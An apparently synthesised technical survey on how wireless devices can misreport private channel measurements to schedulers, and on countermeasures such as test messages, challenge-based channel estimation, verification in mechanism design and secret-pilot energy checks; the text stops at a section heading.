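# Detecting agents who misreport private measurements: test messages, verification stages and energy-based checks

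## Why an agent would lie about what it alone can measure

Many systems divide a shared resource based on reports. A cellular base station chooses which phone to serve next from the signal quality each phone reports, and a planner divides limited supplies according to the need each recipient states. This works if the reports are true, but often only the reporter can know whether they are. A private measurement is a value that one agent can observe and the others know only from its report. A misreport is a report that the agent knows to differ from what it measured. It is an overclaim if it is too high and an underclaim if it is too low. "Agent" here means a device together with whoever programs it and profits from it, because a phone lies only if somebody has set it up to.

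The most fully worked-out cases come from radio, partly because the measurement is private for physical reasons. Kim and Hu (2010) point out that only the user at the receiving end can measure and report the condition of its channel.

### The strongest report wins

In the simplest case, time is divided into short slots, and each slot goes to the link (a transmitter and its receiver, treated as one agent) that reports the strongest channel. Radio channels fade and recover from moment to moment, so serving each link at its peaks moves the most data. But a link that exaggerates keeps every slot it would have won with a true report and gains some it would have lost. Wu (2010), in *Game-Theoretic Strategies for Dynamic Behavior in Cognitive Radio Networks*, therefore expects selfish players to exaggerate under this kind of rule.

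*Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Systems in the Presence of Noncooperative Mobiles* (Kavitha, Altman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two phones and one base station. When both phones report their channels honestly, the first averages 6.00 units of throughput and the second 2.50, for a total of 8.50. If the second phone always reports the best possible value, it takes every slot and averages 3.75, which is also the total because the first phone gets nothing. Lying doesn't improve the second phone's channel, so many of the extra slots are slow, but it still gains by sending data in slots it would not otherwise have had. The base station starts each transmission at a high rate and adds redundant bits until the phone can decode it, which lowers the rate to roughly what the true channel allows.

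A base station that expects this behaviour does best to ignore the second phone's reports and serve the first phone in every slot, for a total of 8.00. That is 0.50 less than it could achieve if it knew when the second phone really had the better channel. Kavitha and colleagues prove more generally that if the base station has only the reports and the long-run channel statistics, every equilibrium is "babbling", meaning that the dishonest phones' reports carry no information and the base station disregards them.

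Racic, Ma and colleagues, in *Exploiting and Defending Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks* (2010), found that popular schedulers for third-generation mobile networks used phones' reports without verifying them. In their simulations, a single rogue phone in a 50-user cell could take up to 92 percent of the slots. The most popular scheduler partly guarded against this by dividing each phone's reported rate by its recent average, so a phone that had recently done well lost priority. An attacker could get around this by raising its reported rate slot after slot until it reached the maximum, then moving to a neighbouring cell, where its average started afresh.

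Agents outside radio are also tempted to lie, though how strongly varies. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) studies a planner who divides a stock among agents with private needs, and finds that they have the most room to exaggerate when supply is moderate. The planner's rule limits even large requests when the stock is very scarce, and everyone gets their full demand anyway when it is plentiful.

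Which way to lie depends on the rule. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance*, examine a base station that serves a group of phones at once and gives more power to those with weaker channels, so that all receive equally well. Here a phone gains by underclaiming, and the extra power comes out of the other phones' share. They estimate that when signals are weak, one phone in 32 underclaiming by a factor of 100 costs the honest phones about 68 percent of their data rate. (The estimate leaves the honest phones out of a sum for simplicity; with them in, the same formula gives about 76 percent.)

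*False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (Jafarli, Ebrahim and Uludag, 2026) describes the same incentive in a scheme where users share one frequency at different power levels. A strong user that slightly understates its channel quality, but still reports a better channel than its partner, leaves their ranking unchanged and gives the base station nothing unusual to detect. A weak user that overstates its channel quality loses power, so that lie makes sense mainly where the ranking itself brings some reward.

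### Liars, faulty sensors and saboteurs

An agent can report a false value without lying. Zhang and colleagues list software errors as a cause, alongside greedy users and malicious attackers. Ordinary measurement noise scatters reports around the true value, and Jafarli and colleagues note that most of the research models bad channel reports this way. A deliberate falsehood instead shifts the report in a direction the agent chooses. This difference helps to separate lies from errors but does not fully do so, because a badly calibrated sensor also shifts reports in one direction. By the definition above, the sensor's output is an error rather than a misreport, because the agent does not know that the value is wrong.

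Agents that knowingly misreport can have different motives. Wu assumes that selfish players pursue their own interest but will not harm others if doing so also hurts themselves. A malicious player wants to do as much damage as possible. The threat of a lower data rate can keep selfish players honest, because lying would leave them worse off. It may not deter an agent that accepts a loss to hurt others, and it has no effect on a broken sensor.

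It is a realistic worry that manufacturers will make devices misreport for commercial gain. Kavitha and colleagues cite reports that some Wi-Fi equipment tries to transmit more often than the standard allows, presumably because the maker wants a more competitive product, and they expect the same motive to affect channel reports from phones. Compliance tests offer limited protection because they cover only published scenarios. Kavitha and colleagues also cite a simulation in which dishonest phones raised their throughput by 5 percent while the system as a whole lost 20 percent.

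### Two links in one band

Without a base station, the links have to settle the division among themselves. Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, study links in the kind of band that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use, where no central authority assigns frequencies. The fraction of the power sent by transmitter i that arrives at receiver j is the channel gain, written c_ij. It is a direct gain if i = j, meaning that the power reaches the link's own receiver, and a cross gain if it reaches somebody else's. Each receiver treats the other links' signals as noise, and the highest data rate that a link can reach, in bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, is

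log2(1 + signal / (noise + interference)).

Where power or interference varies across the band, the link's total is the sum over the pieces, each weighted by its width.

Their symmetric example has two links with direct gains of 1, cross gains of 1/4, noise of 1 and a bandwidth of 1. Suppose each transmitter has power 100. If both spread their power evenly over the whole band, each receiver gets a signal of 100 against noise of 1 and interference of 25, so the rate is log2(1 + 100/26), about 2.28. If each link keeps to its own half of the band, the interference disappears and the power in that half is twice as dense, so the rate is ½ log2(1 + 200), about 3.83. As power grows, the first rate levels off at log2(5), about 2.32, while the second rises without limit. Spreading does even worse when the cross gains are as large as the direct gains. *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks* (2008)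 works through that case and finds that, with a signal 1,000 times the noise, splitting the band gives about five times the rate.

But selfish links will not stay in their own halves if they interact only once. If link 2 stays in its half, link 1 does best by keeping five-eighths of its power in its own half and putting the rest into link 2's.

| What the links do (power 100 each) | Rate of link 1 | Rate of link 2 |
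|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to its half | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Link 1 invades, link 2 keeps to its half | 4.14 | 1.74 |
| Both spread over the whole band | 2.28 | 2.28 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The even split is not one, because link 1 can raise its own result from 3.83 to 4.14. Two links that both spread their power evenly are in equilibrium. A link with a fixed power budget does best by putting power where noise plus interference is lowest, and when the other link spreads evenly, that level is the same everywhere, so the best response is to spread evenly too.

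Etkin and colleagues show that this full-spread outcome is the only equilibrium when the cross gains at each receiver add up to less than the direct gain. Here the cross gain is 1/4 and the direct gain is 1, so two selfish links that meet once end up at 2.28 each.

### Repetition and the threat of punishment

Neighbouring networks usually coexist for months, which changes their incentive to lie. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same round repeatedly and can react to what happened earlier. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, also interpret δ as the probability that the game continues for another round.

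Trigger punishment uses that future as a threat. Each link keeps to its half as long as every link has done so in all earlier rounds. After any breach, both spread over the whole band forever. Hoang and colleagues give the condition under which the threat works. Write D for the payoff from one round of cheating, C for cooperation and P for punishment. Cheating does not pay if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

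With the figures in the table, this is 0.32/1.86, or about 0.17. A link that values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one therefore does better by staying in its half.

The threat is believable because full-spread is itself an equilibrium. Once the other link has started spreading, spreading is also the best reply, so carrying out the punishment takes no self-sacrifice. In the model of *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (2007), spreading evenly remains an equilibrium whatever channel gains the users observe, so links can fall back on it without believing each other's reports. The punishment can be temporary if it lasts long enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

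Punishment can't push a link below its full-spread rate, because a link that spreads its own power evenly gets at least that rate whatever the others do. Etkin and colleagues show that, if the links are patient enough, repetition can sustain any feasible division that gives every link more than this floor, and none that gives some link less. This result is favorable for links that are equals.

Cooperation is harder to enforce when a strong link faces a weak one. In another of their examples, the transmitters have powers of 10 and 1, and both cross gains are 1.1. By the rate formula, the strong link gets about 2.53 when both links spread their power over the whole band, but only about 2.20 when they split the band evenly. The split would raise the weak link's rate from about 0.12 to 0.79, but the weak link has no way to enforce it, because the strong link does better when cooperation breaks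 down.

### Where the lie enters

Everything so far assumes that both links know all the gains, because a good division depends on them. *A Tutorial on IEEE 802.11bn Multi-AP Coordination for Wi-Fi 8* (2026) evaluates a scheme in a present-day version of the two-link case, a pair of adjacent flats that each have one Wi-Fi access point and one device. In this scheme, one access point lets its neighbour transmit at the same time under a power cap. The scheme did better than uncoordinated access when the devices were in favourable positions, but the capped access point lost packets when each device was near the other flat's access point.

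In the protocol of Etkin and colleagues the transmitters take turns sending a pilot, a known signal of agreed power, and all the receivers measure how much of it arrives. The links then exchange their results over a slow control channel, and each computes the fair division from the pooled numbers. But only receiver j can observe c_ij. Every gain in the calculation is some link's private measurement, and a link that wants a bigger share can send a false one. (It can also send its own pilot at the wrong power, which falsifies what the others measure.)

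A link can raise its own rate by understating its direct gain. In the symmetric example, suppose the rule splits the band into two separate pieces, sized so that both links should reach the same rate. If both report honestly, each gets half the band and a rate of 3.83. If link 1 instead reports a direct gain of 0.1 when the true value is 1, the rule gives it about 67.5 percent of the band to make up for the apparently poor channel, so that both links should reach 2.69. Link 2 does get 2.69, but link 1 can reach 4.87 because its true gain is still 1.

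Lying earns link 1 more than the 4.14 it would get from openly invading the other half, and the gain lasts as long as nobody notices. Trigger punishment as described so far would never start, because link 1 transmits where the rule assigned it. Link 2 also still gets more than the 2.28 it would get from full-spread, so even if it suspected the truth, it would lose by abandoning the arrangement for good.

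Other rules reward lies in the opposite direction. If a link must lower its power according to the interference its neighbour reports, the neighbour gains by overstating the cross gain. The threat of full-spread can deter such lies only if they can be detected, for instance by sending a test message that the receiver could not decode if its claim were too high, or by comparing the received power with the power implied by the reports.

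## Test messages that an overclaiming agent cannot answer

A link that claims good reception should be able to read a message that a link with poor reception could not. Etkin and colleagues turn this into a check. Transmitter i takes the channel gain that receiver j has reported, works out the highest data rate that such a gain would support, and sends a test message encoded at that rate. Receiver j has to decode the message and send its contents back. With bandwidth B, transmit power P_i and noise N0 per hertz, the rate of the test message is

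B log2(1 + c_ij P_i / (N0 B)).

This is the rate formula from the two-link example without the interference term, so the other transmitters have to stay silent during the test. Every noisy channel has a maximum rate of this kind. A receiver can decode a long message with almost no errors below that rate, but no receiver can do so above it, however well designed. A receiver that inflates its report therefore gets a message that its true channel cannot carry.

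Suppose the power is 10, the noise and the bandwidth are both 1, and the true gain is 0.5. The channel then supports log2(1 + 5) ≈ 2.58 bits per second per hertz.

| Gain that j reports | Rate of the test message | Can j decode it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.58 | Yes |
| 0.5 (true) | 2.58 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 2.81 | No |
| 1 | 3.46 | No |

In practice the boundary is less exact. Messages have a limited length and an honest receiver's measurement is slightly off, so the transmitter has to test somewhat below the claimed rate to avoid failing honest links. As a result, a receiver can exaggerate slightly and still pass. If the transmitter tests at 90 percent of the claimed rate, for example, a receiver with a true gain of 0.5 can report any gain up to about 0.63 without failing.

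The test suits cross gains, where sender and receiver belong to different links. It can catch a receiver that exaggerates the interference it suffers to make its neighbour reduce power. It helps little with direct gains, because a transmitter can tell its own receiver the message. Etkin and colleagues catch inflated direct gains by having other links measure the suspect's actual communication rate. An accomplice with better reception could also defeat the test by decoding the message and passing it on, so a correct answer proves only that someone received the message.

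### Why an underclaim passes

A receiver with a true gain of 0.5 that reports 0.2 gets a test at 1.58, decodes it easily and passes. If the transmitter suspects underreporting and sends a harder test at 2.58, the receiver can decode the message and deliberately return a wrong answer. A correct answer shows that the receiver can decode the message, but the transmitter can't tell whether a wrong answer is deliberate.

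*A Study on False Channel Condition Reporting Attacks in Wireless Networks* (Kim and Hu, 2010) leaves underclaims out of its defence, partly because an agent can always make its real channel worse, for example by modifying its antenna. A phone with a weakened antenna isn't strictly misreporting, because its report matches what it measured. But a phone could weaken its reception only during the tests and restore it when the data arrives.

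Their other reason is that an underclaiming agent only reduces its own chances of being served. That is true when the agent reporting the strongest channel is served, but not under every rule. In the system that Zhang and colleagues study, the base station gives more power to phones that report weaker channels, so a phone that understates its channel by a factor of 100 gets 100 times the signal quality the base station intended for it. If it is one of 32 otherwise similar phones, it gets about 76 percent of the transmit power instead of its fair share of about 3 percent. A test message would miss this phone and catch only phones that overclaim, which in this system lose some of their power to the others.

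Jafarli and colleagues describe a larger underclaim, in which a strong user reports a channel worse than its weak partner's. The base station then swaps their roles and gives the strong user the larger share of the power. The strong user still decodes its own signal easily, but the weak user gets a role that its channel can't support. Test messages would not detect this, though they could expose a weak user that overclaims to get a higher ranking.

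### Challenges at several levels of difficulty

A single test message gives a yes-or-no check of one claim. Kim and Hu extend the idea so that a base station can estimate each phone's channel without relying on the phone's report. They measure the channel by the ratio of signal to interference plus noise. The base station sends messages, called challenges, that each contain a value only the base station knows. A phone that decodes the challenge returns the value, and the base station compares it with the one it sent.

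The value has to be unpredictable, or a phone could answer without hearing anything. Kim and Hu take it from a pseudorandom number generator. They contrast this with JANUS, an earlier defence in which a base station sends request packets and relies on an exaggerated link becoming congested. JANUS doesn't protect those packets cryptographically, so an attacker can guess when to send a response and avoid detection.

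The base station sends L challenges of increasing difficulty, each aimed at a different signal quality. Ideally, a phone would decode a challenge exactly when its signal quality is above the target. One round would then be enough to estimate each phone's signal quality. For example, a phone that answered the third challenge but not the fourth would have a signal quality between the third and fourth targets.

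A network may not have enough transmission formats to build all these levels, so Kim and Hu suggest two ways to adjust a challenge's difficulty. The base station can make a challenge easier by sending the same signal twice. When the phone adds the two copies, the signal energy rises fourfold and the noise power only twofold, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. The base station can make a challenge harder by adding noise to the signal before transmitting it.

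The chance of passing a challenge rises gradually as the channel improves, because only an infinitely long message would give a sharp cutoff. A phone slightly below the target therefore sometimes succeeds, and one slightly above it sometimes fails. To account for this, the base station repeats the challenges, counts the phone's successes on each over the last W time slots, and sets a threshold T between 0 and 1. Starting from the easiest challenge, it looks for the first one that the phone answered fewer than W × T times. It then places the phone's channel in the range between the previous challenge's target and this one's. If the phone reached the threshold on every challenge, it gets the top range.

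With W = 20 and T = 0.7, a phone needs 14 correct answers at each level. If it gives 20, 19, 16, 9 and 2 correct answers at the first five levels, it first falls below 14 at the fourth, so the estimate lies between the third and fourth targets.

Scoring a phone over a window of challenges makes the test fairly decisive. A phone that decodes each challenge 90 percent of the time has about a 99.8 percent chance of decoding at least 14 out of 20, while one that decodes each challenge half the time has about a 6 percent chance. With a window of 100 and the same 70 percent threshold, the second phone's chance drops to about 4 in 100,000.

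To predict the accuracy of the scheme, Kim and Hu calculate the probability of each possible estimate. An estimate at level i requires the phone to reach the threshold on challenges 1 to i and miss it on challenge i + 1:

P(estimate = i) = P(S_1 ≥ WT) × … × P(S_i ≥ WT) × P(S_(i+1) < WT),

where S_i is the number of correct answers to challenge i within the window. Each S_i follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in W tosses of a biased coin. Weighting the size of each error by its probability gives the average error.

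A longer challenge value lowers the estimate because there are more bits to get right, and a higher threshold lowers it because more answers must be correct. Making the challenges easier to decode at their target quality raises the estimate. A longer window makes the estimate more accurate when the channel is steady but slower to follow a change.

### What guessing can gain

A phone with a poor channel can either try to decode the challenge as an honest phone would, or guess. Kim and Hu show that guessing cannot do better than decoding. The best possible decoder picks the value that is most likely given the received signal, so a phone that ignores the signal and guesses cannot improve its chances.

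They illustrate this with a single bit, which the base station sends as +1 or −1. The phone receives that number plus random noise and reads the bit from the sign of the result. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the phone gets the bit right about 84 percent of the time, while a guess is right half the time. For a 20-bit value, the chance of decoding every bit correctly is about 3 percent, compared with one in a million for guessing them all.

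So a dishonest phone gets the same estimate, on average, as an honest phone with the same channel, however short the challenge value is. Short values still make the estimates worse, because a phone that receives nothing can guess a one-bit challenge correctly half the time. The result also depends on honest phones always returning their best guess. If they didn't answer when they were uncertain, a dishonest phone that always answered would score higher than an honest phone with the same reception.

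### How the scheme did in simulation

Kim and Hu tested the scheme in a simulated third-generation mobile network. The network graded channel quality from 0 to 30, with each step a change of about one decibel, or roughly a quarter, in the ratio of signal to interference and noise. The base station made a new estimate every 2 milliseconds, and the researchers ran each setting five times.

They first held the channel constant at level 15. The average error stayed below one level for every window they tried and fell to 0.05 levels with a window of 100. The conditions were favourable, because they had also tuned the length and difficulty of the challenges for this level.

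They then let the channel vary, using standard models of an indoor user moving at 3 km/h, a pedestrian-area user at 15 km/h and a vehicle at 120 km/h. The error was larger but usually no more than one level. Lengthening the window helped much less than before, because the channel changed while the base station was still counting. A window of 100 slots lasts a fifth of a second, in which the vehicle travels nearly 7 metres. Honest and dishonest phones had errors of similar size, so dishonest phones could gain little from the loss of accuracy.

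In another experiment, half the phones in a cell always claimed the best possible channel. Kim and Hu measured the honest phones' throughput under three scheduling rules. When the base station served whichever phone reported the strongest channel, the liars took service away from the honest phones. Kim (2012), in the dissertation *Secure resource management in networks*, reports that an overclaiming attacker could take all the service under a scheduler of this kind. Proportional fair, a popular scheduler that takes recent averages into account, protected the honest phones but gave up some efficiency. The third rule served the phone with the strongest channel according to the challenges. It usually gave the honest phones more throughput than proportional fair did, except when an estimate was too high and the base station sent data faster than the phone could decode it.

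These liars didn't necessarily benefit, because a phone that overclaims gets data at a rate too high for its channel and may lose much of it. Kim and Hu therefore assume attackers who want to hurt others. In the two-phone example of Kavitha and colleagues, however, the base station adapts its rate until the phone can decode, and overclaiming benefits the phone. The challenges should work against both kinds of liar, because neither can raise its estimate by lying about its channel.

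The last experiment tested relaying, in which a phone with poor reception receives its data through another phone with a better channel. A malicious phone may exaggerate its channel to attract that traffic and then drop it. When the victim was close to the base station, its throughput was much higher with the challenges than without them. The difference shrank as the victim moved away, because it had less capacity to lose. Adding a second relay also weakened the attack, even without the challenges.

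The evidence is all from simulation, and the 2010 paper does not evaluate how much capacity the challenges themselves use up.

### Selecting phones without accusing them

The base station could compare its estimates with the reports and punish any phone that claims too much. Kim and Hu decide against this because it would sometimes punish honest phones. With a new estimate every 2 milliseconds, even a 1 percent false alarm rate would mean about five accusations per second against each honest phone. False alarms would do more damage under the trigger punishment in the radio example, where a single one permanently ends cooperation.

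They propose using the estimate to choose which phone to serve. The base station can still use the chosen phone's own report to set the transmission rate. An overclaiming phone is then worse off even if nobody identifies it, because it wins no extra slots and loses more data in the slots it gets, where the transmissions are too fast for its channel. If the estimate for an honest phone is a little low, the phone may miss a few slots, but the base station does not cut it off.

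Kim and Hu also considered alternatives. Monitoring phones for unusual behaviour has the same problem of false alarms, and a fair scheduler gives up much of the efficiency that makes channel reports useful. Where a phone relays data for another, the receiver could compare the throughput it gets with the throughput implied by the relay's report, but a dishonest receiver could deny having received anything. In the journal version of *A Study on False Channel Condition Reporting Attacks in Wireless Networks*, Kim and Hu (2014) conclude from their case studies that an effective defence needs a secure estimate of the channel.

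The scheme depends on a base station that everyone trusts, and it covers only the channel between the base station and each phone. It doesn't extend to a chain of phones, where each phone measures the next and may have reasons to lie. The two links sharing a band have no trusted party either, so a dishonest transmitter could send its test message too weakly and make an honest receiver fail.

### Partial verification

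Economists study the same asymmetry more generally. A planner wants to base a decision on something only the agent knows, called the agent's type, and can partly check the agent's claims. In the radio case, the type is the true channel gain.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, model this by letting the agent's type determine which messages it can send. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019), in the working paper *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, interpret the model as one where some false reports are always caught and others never are. Punishment is so severe that the agent chooses only among reports that won't be caught. With an ideal test message, a link is caught if and only if it reports more than its true gain.

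Under the revelation principle, any outcome that a planner can achieve with some set of rules can also be achieved with rules under which agents report truthfully. Green and Laffont show that the principle still holds under what they call the nested range condition: if type A can pass as type B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Ideal test messages satisfy this condition because a link can pass as any weaker link, and therefore also as any link weaker than that one.

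The safety margin for honest links violates the condition. When the transmitter tests at 90 percent of the claimed rate, a link with a gain of 0.50 can pass as 0.63, and a link with 0.63 can pass as 0.81, but a link with 0.50 cannot pass as 0.81. Suppose a base station wants to serve only links with a gain of at least 0.63. If it serves every link that reports 0.63 or more and passes the matching test, it also serves links with 0.50. If it serves only those that report 0.81 and pass, it serves exactly the links it wants, but those with 0.63 have to report 0.81 falsely to be served. Green and Laffont's example, which Ball and Kattwinkel retell, has the same structure, with three abstract types.

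Ball and Kattwinkel argue that the difficulty comes from treating a report and a test as the same thing. If the base station separates them, a link with a gain of 0.63 can report that value, and the base station can give it the test for 0.81. That link passes, but a link with a gain of 0.50 that also reports 0.63 fails.

### Tests that agents pass only with some probability

Partial verification treats the outcome of a challenge as certain, but in practice the same agent may pass or fail. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, therefore give the planner a set of pass-fail tests and give each type a probability of passing each one. The agent reports its type, the planner chooses a test, and the agent decides whether to try. An agent that doesn't try fails, and the planner can't tell whether the failure was deliberate. They cite an example from the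 economist Roger Myerson, in which a good pianist can play badly on purpose but a bad pianist can't play well.

The difference between overclaims and underclaims holds more generally. Suppose that one type of agent can always pass a test and another always fails it. The planner can use the test to reserve a prize for the type that passes, but not for the type that fails, because the abler type would fail deliberately to win it.

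Because passing the test depends partly on chance, an agent must also weigh the gain from lying against the risk of failing. If an agent gets 3 for honesty, 4 for a successful lie and nothing for a failed test, lying has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of passing is more than three in four. A planner able to impose unlimited punishments could make an imperfect test nearly as effective as a perfect one. In Ball and Kattwinkel's applications, the agent can always walk away, which limits the punishment. The full-spread rate sets a similar limit for radio links.

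Their main question is whether the planner can settle on one test for each type. They call test A more discerning than test B for a given type if the planner can use A to imitate B without making things easier for anybody else. The planner gives test A and then converts the result, counting a pass on A as a pass on B with probability k1 and a failure on A as a pass on B with probability k0, where k1 is at least as large as k0. Write a(t) and b(t) for the chances that type t passes A and B. Then A is more discerning for type θ if the planner can choose k1 and k0 so that

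- a(θ) k1 + (1 − a(θ)) k0 = b(θ), which leaves type θ exactly as likely to pass as on test B, and
- a(t) k1 + (1 − a(t)) k0 ≤ b(t) for every other type t, which leaves no other type more likely to pass than on B.

A test that is more discerning for type θ than every other available test is the best one for screening out all other types. If every type has such a test, the planner loses nothing by giving each agent the test for the type it reports. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove the converse, that an assignment of tests to types that is good enough for every possible decision must give each type a test that is more discerning for it than every other available test. When every result is certain and each type can pass its own test, this condition reduces to Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

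### Whether the radio test qualifies

With sharp cutoffs, the best test for a link is the one set at its true gain. An easier test adds nothing, because the link passes both and any other link that passes the harder test also passes the easier one. A test set above the link's true gain adds nothing either, because the link always fails it, and the planner can reproduce that by counting every result as a failure. Every stronger link also passes the best test, so it screens out overclaims but not underclaims.

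The condition can fail when success curves are gradual. Ball and Kattwinkel's shortcut for checking it requires each type to be at least as likely to pass its own test as any other test. A radio link is more likely to pass tests easier than its own, so the definition has to be applied directly. The following probabilities have the shape of a typical success curve.

| | Weak link | Middle link | Strong link |
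|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easier test | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Passes the harder test | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the planner uses the harder test in place of the easier one for the middle link, it has to count at least 80 percent of failures as passes to raise that link's chance of passing from 50 to 90 percent. The weak link then passes at least 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent on the easier test. If the planner instead uses the easier test in place of the harder one, it has to discard some passes to lower the middle link's chance from 90 to 50 percent. The weak link then still passes about 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent on the harder test. Neither test can replace the other, so the middle link has no single best test.

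The planner must then choose tests to suit its decision. Ball and Kattwinkel show that it may need to choose between tests at random when different tests deter different lies.

Kim and Hu's window largely removes the problem. If the base station repeats each test 100 times and requires 70 correct answers, the middle link almost always passes the easier test and the weak link almost never does. On the harder test, the strong link almost always passes and the other two almost never do. The cutoffs are then nearly sharp, and the easier test is nearly the best one for the middle link, but the base station must send 200 messages.

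## Energy-based checks

A receiver can measure power without decoding the signal, by adding up the energy that reaches its antenna. Links can use these measurements to check a report, by comparing the power a receiver announces with the power its reported gains imply. They can also check conduct, by listening for transmissions in a slot assigned to another link. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail the other. The link that understated its direct gain in the two-link example would never fail a conduct check, because it transmits only where the rule allows.

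### Secret pilot powers

Test messages check one gain at a time and miss underclaims. Etkin and colleagues add a check, called multiple pilots, that covers all of a receiver's cross gains at once and detects many overclaims and underclaims. The links check receiver i as follows.

1. Receiver i reports its cross gain c_ji from every other transmitter j.
2. Each of those transmitters picks a random power P_j and keeps it secret. They all transmit at the same time, using signals that resemble random noise.
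3. Receiver i announces the total power it receives.
4. The other links exchange their values of P_j and check whether the announced total equals the sum of c_ji P_j.

(The published description at one point has system j make the announcement, but the check only makes sense if it comes from the receiver whose gains are in question.)

Suppose receiver 1 has true cross gains of 0.5 from transmitter 2 and 2 from transmitter 3, and the secret powers are 3 and 7. Ignoring noise, it receives 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 15.5.

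| Gains that receiver 1 reported | Total it has to announce | Can it work out this total? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2 (true) | 15.5 | Yes, by measuring it |
| 1 and 2 | 17 | No |
| 0.25 and 2 | 14.75 | No |
| 1 and 4 | 31 | Yes, by doubling what it measures |

A receiver that reported 1 and 2 has to add half of transmitter 2's power to the total it measured, but it doesn't know that power and can't work it out from the total alone. If the powers had been 7 and 6, the receiver would also have measured 15.5, but it would have had to announce 19 instead of 17. Because the signals are noise-like, a receiver with a single antenna can't tell how much of the total came from each transmitter. A receiver with several antennas might separate the signals by direction and work out the powers.

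### Why a common factor escapes

A receiver that reports both gains at twice their true values can pass the check without any secret information. Doubling the gains doubles the required total whatever the powers are, so a receiver that measures 15.5 can announce 31.

No other kind of lie is safe for every choice of powers. In the example, raising transmitter 2's power by 4 and lowering transmitter 3's by 1 leaves the measured total unchanged, because 0.5 × 4 = 2 × 1. The receiver can't detect the change, so it makes the same announcement in both cases. That announcement can pass both times only if the reported gains also balance, which requires transmitter 3's reported gain to be four times transmitter 2's, the same ratio as the true gains. The same argument applies to every pair of transmitters, so a receiver can be sure of passing only if it multiplies all its cross gains by the same factor.

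Multiplying every value by the same factor is equivalent to changing the unit of measurement. A receiver whose power meter reads twice the true value would honestly report 1 and 4 and announce 31. The check therefore can't distinguish between this lie, a calibration error and an honest report from a more sensitive receiver.

The check is more effective when there are more links. With ten links, each receiver reports nine cross gains, and a liar who wants to avoid detection must multiply them all by the same factor. With two links, each receiver reports only one cross gain, and any false value equals the true value times some factor, so the check can't detect a lie.

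Test messages catch some of the remaining misreports. A receiver that multiplies all its gains by a factor above 1 can't decode messages sent at the rates those gains would support. Together, the two checks leave only factors below 1 undetected. Such a lie is unattractive if neighbours reduce their power according to the interference a receiver reports, because understating the interference leads to more of it. To catch such lies under other rules, Etkin and colleagues compare the reported gains with the likely positions of the devices.

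A transmitter can exploit the same weakness by sending every pilot at twice its declared power. All the receivers then measure twice the true gain from it. Their totals in the multiple-pilots check still agree with their reports, because the transmitter's signal is again twice as strong as declared.

As with test messages, a link's own transmitter could tell its receiver the secret transmit power, so the check doesn't cover direct gains. An accomplice among the other transmitters could also leak its power. The receiver has to commit to its reported gains before the other transmitters reveal their powers, or it could adjust the gains to fit.

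### Noise and repeated rounds

In practice, even an honest receiver's total won't match exactly. Its own electronics add noise, which it can measure while everyone is silent and then subtract. The pilots' measured power also fluctuates, because they are random signals observed for a limited time. *Adaptive frequency-domain CFAR for robust spectrum sensing* (Shams, Abouelfadl and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation that the average power of random noise over N samples has a standard deviation, or typical error, of the true power divided by √N. The same applies to noise-like pilots.

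If the receiver's noise has a power of 1, the total in the example is 16.5 before subtraction. With 100 samples, the typical error is 1.65, which is larger than the 1.5 gap between the true total and the total implied by the false report of 1 and 2. With 10,000 samples, the error falls to about 0.165, and the gap is about nine times the error.

The checkers have to allow for such errors, which lets a liar sometimes pass by guessing. Suppose they accept any total within 0.5 of the expected one and draw each power uniformly between 0 and 10. A receiver that reports 1 and 2 and guesses as well as it can will pass about 24 percent of the time. It will pass five rounds in a row, with new powers each time, less than once in a thousand tries. Extra rounds also make an honest receiver more likely to fail by bad luck. With 10,000 samples, it would miss by more than 0.5 about once in 400 rounds like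 the one above.

Smaller lies can be detected by combining several rounds. A report of 0.55 instead of 0.5 changes the required total by at most 0.5, so it would usually pass any single round. But the checkers know the powers and the announced totals, so after several rounds they can calculate which gains fit best. With 10,000 samples per round, about a dozen rounds would be enough to tell 0.5 from 0.55. More rounds don't expose a receiver that multiplies every total by the same factor, such as two, because it is consistent in every round.

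### Listening for intruders

Hoang and colleagues describe the protocol of Etkin and colleagues as using test messages together with "energy detection", but don't explain the second part. They appear to mean the multiple-pilots check, the only check in the protocol that compares total received power with the reported gains. Engineers normally use the term for the simpler task of measuring the power in a band to decide whether anyone is transmitting.

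Etkin and colleagues assume that after each round of the repeated game, every link can observe what the others did. Detection in this sense gives links a way to do that. Wu provides a method for a protocol in which only one link at a time may transmit. Each time slot has three phases. In the first, the links exchange information such as their channel gains. In the second, each link uses the shared rule to work out which link may use the slot. In the third, that link transmits.

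The link that owns the slot also has to check whether other links transmit in it. It can't easily hear them over its own signal, so it stops transmitting for part of the third phase and listens. If it detects a transmission, it alerts the others at the start of the next slot, and all the links switch to non-cooperative play as a punishment.

The owner keeps its listening times secret because an intruder that knew them could transmit during the rest of the slot without risk. Suppose the owner divides each slot into ten equal parts and listens during one chosen at random. An intruder that transmits during three of the parts has a 30 percent chance of overlapping with the listening time in each slot, and about a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten slots. The intruder could try to hear whether the owner has paused, but it would also have to stop transmitting to listen.

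An alarm doesn't identify the intruder. This matters less if the punishment is for all links to stop cooperating, because they can start it without knowing which link is responsible. But the detector also responds to signals from outside the group, so in an unlicensed band, a newly arrived device or a microwave oven could trigger the punishment even when no link has cheated.

### The threshold and its errors

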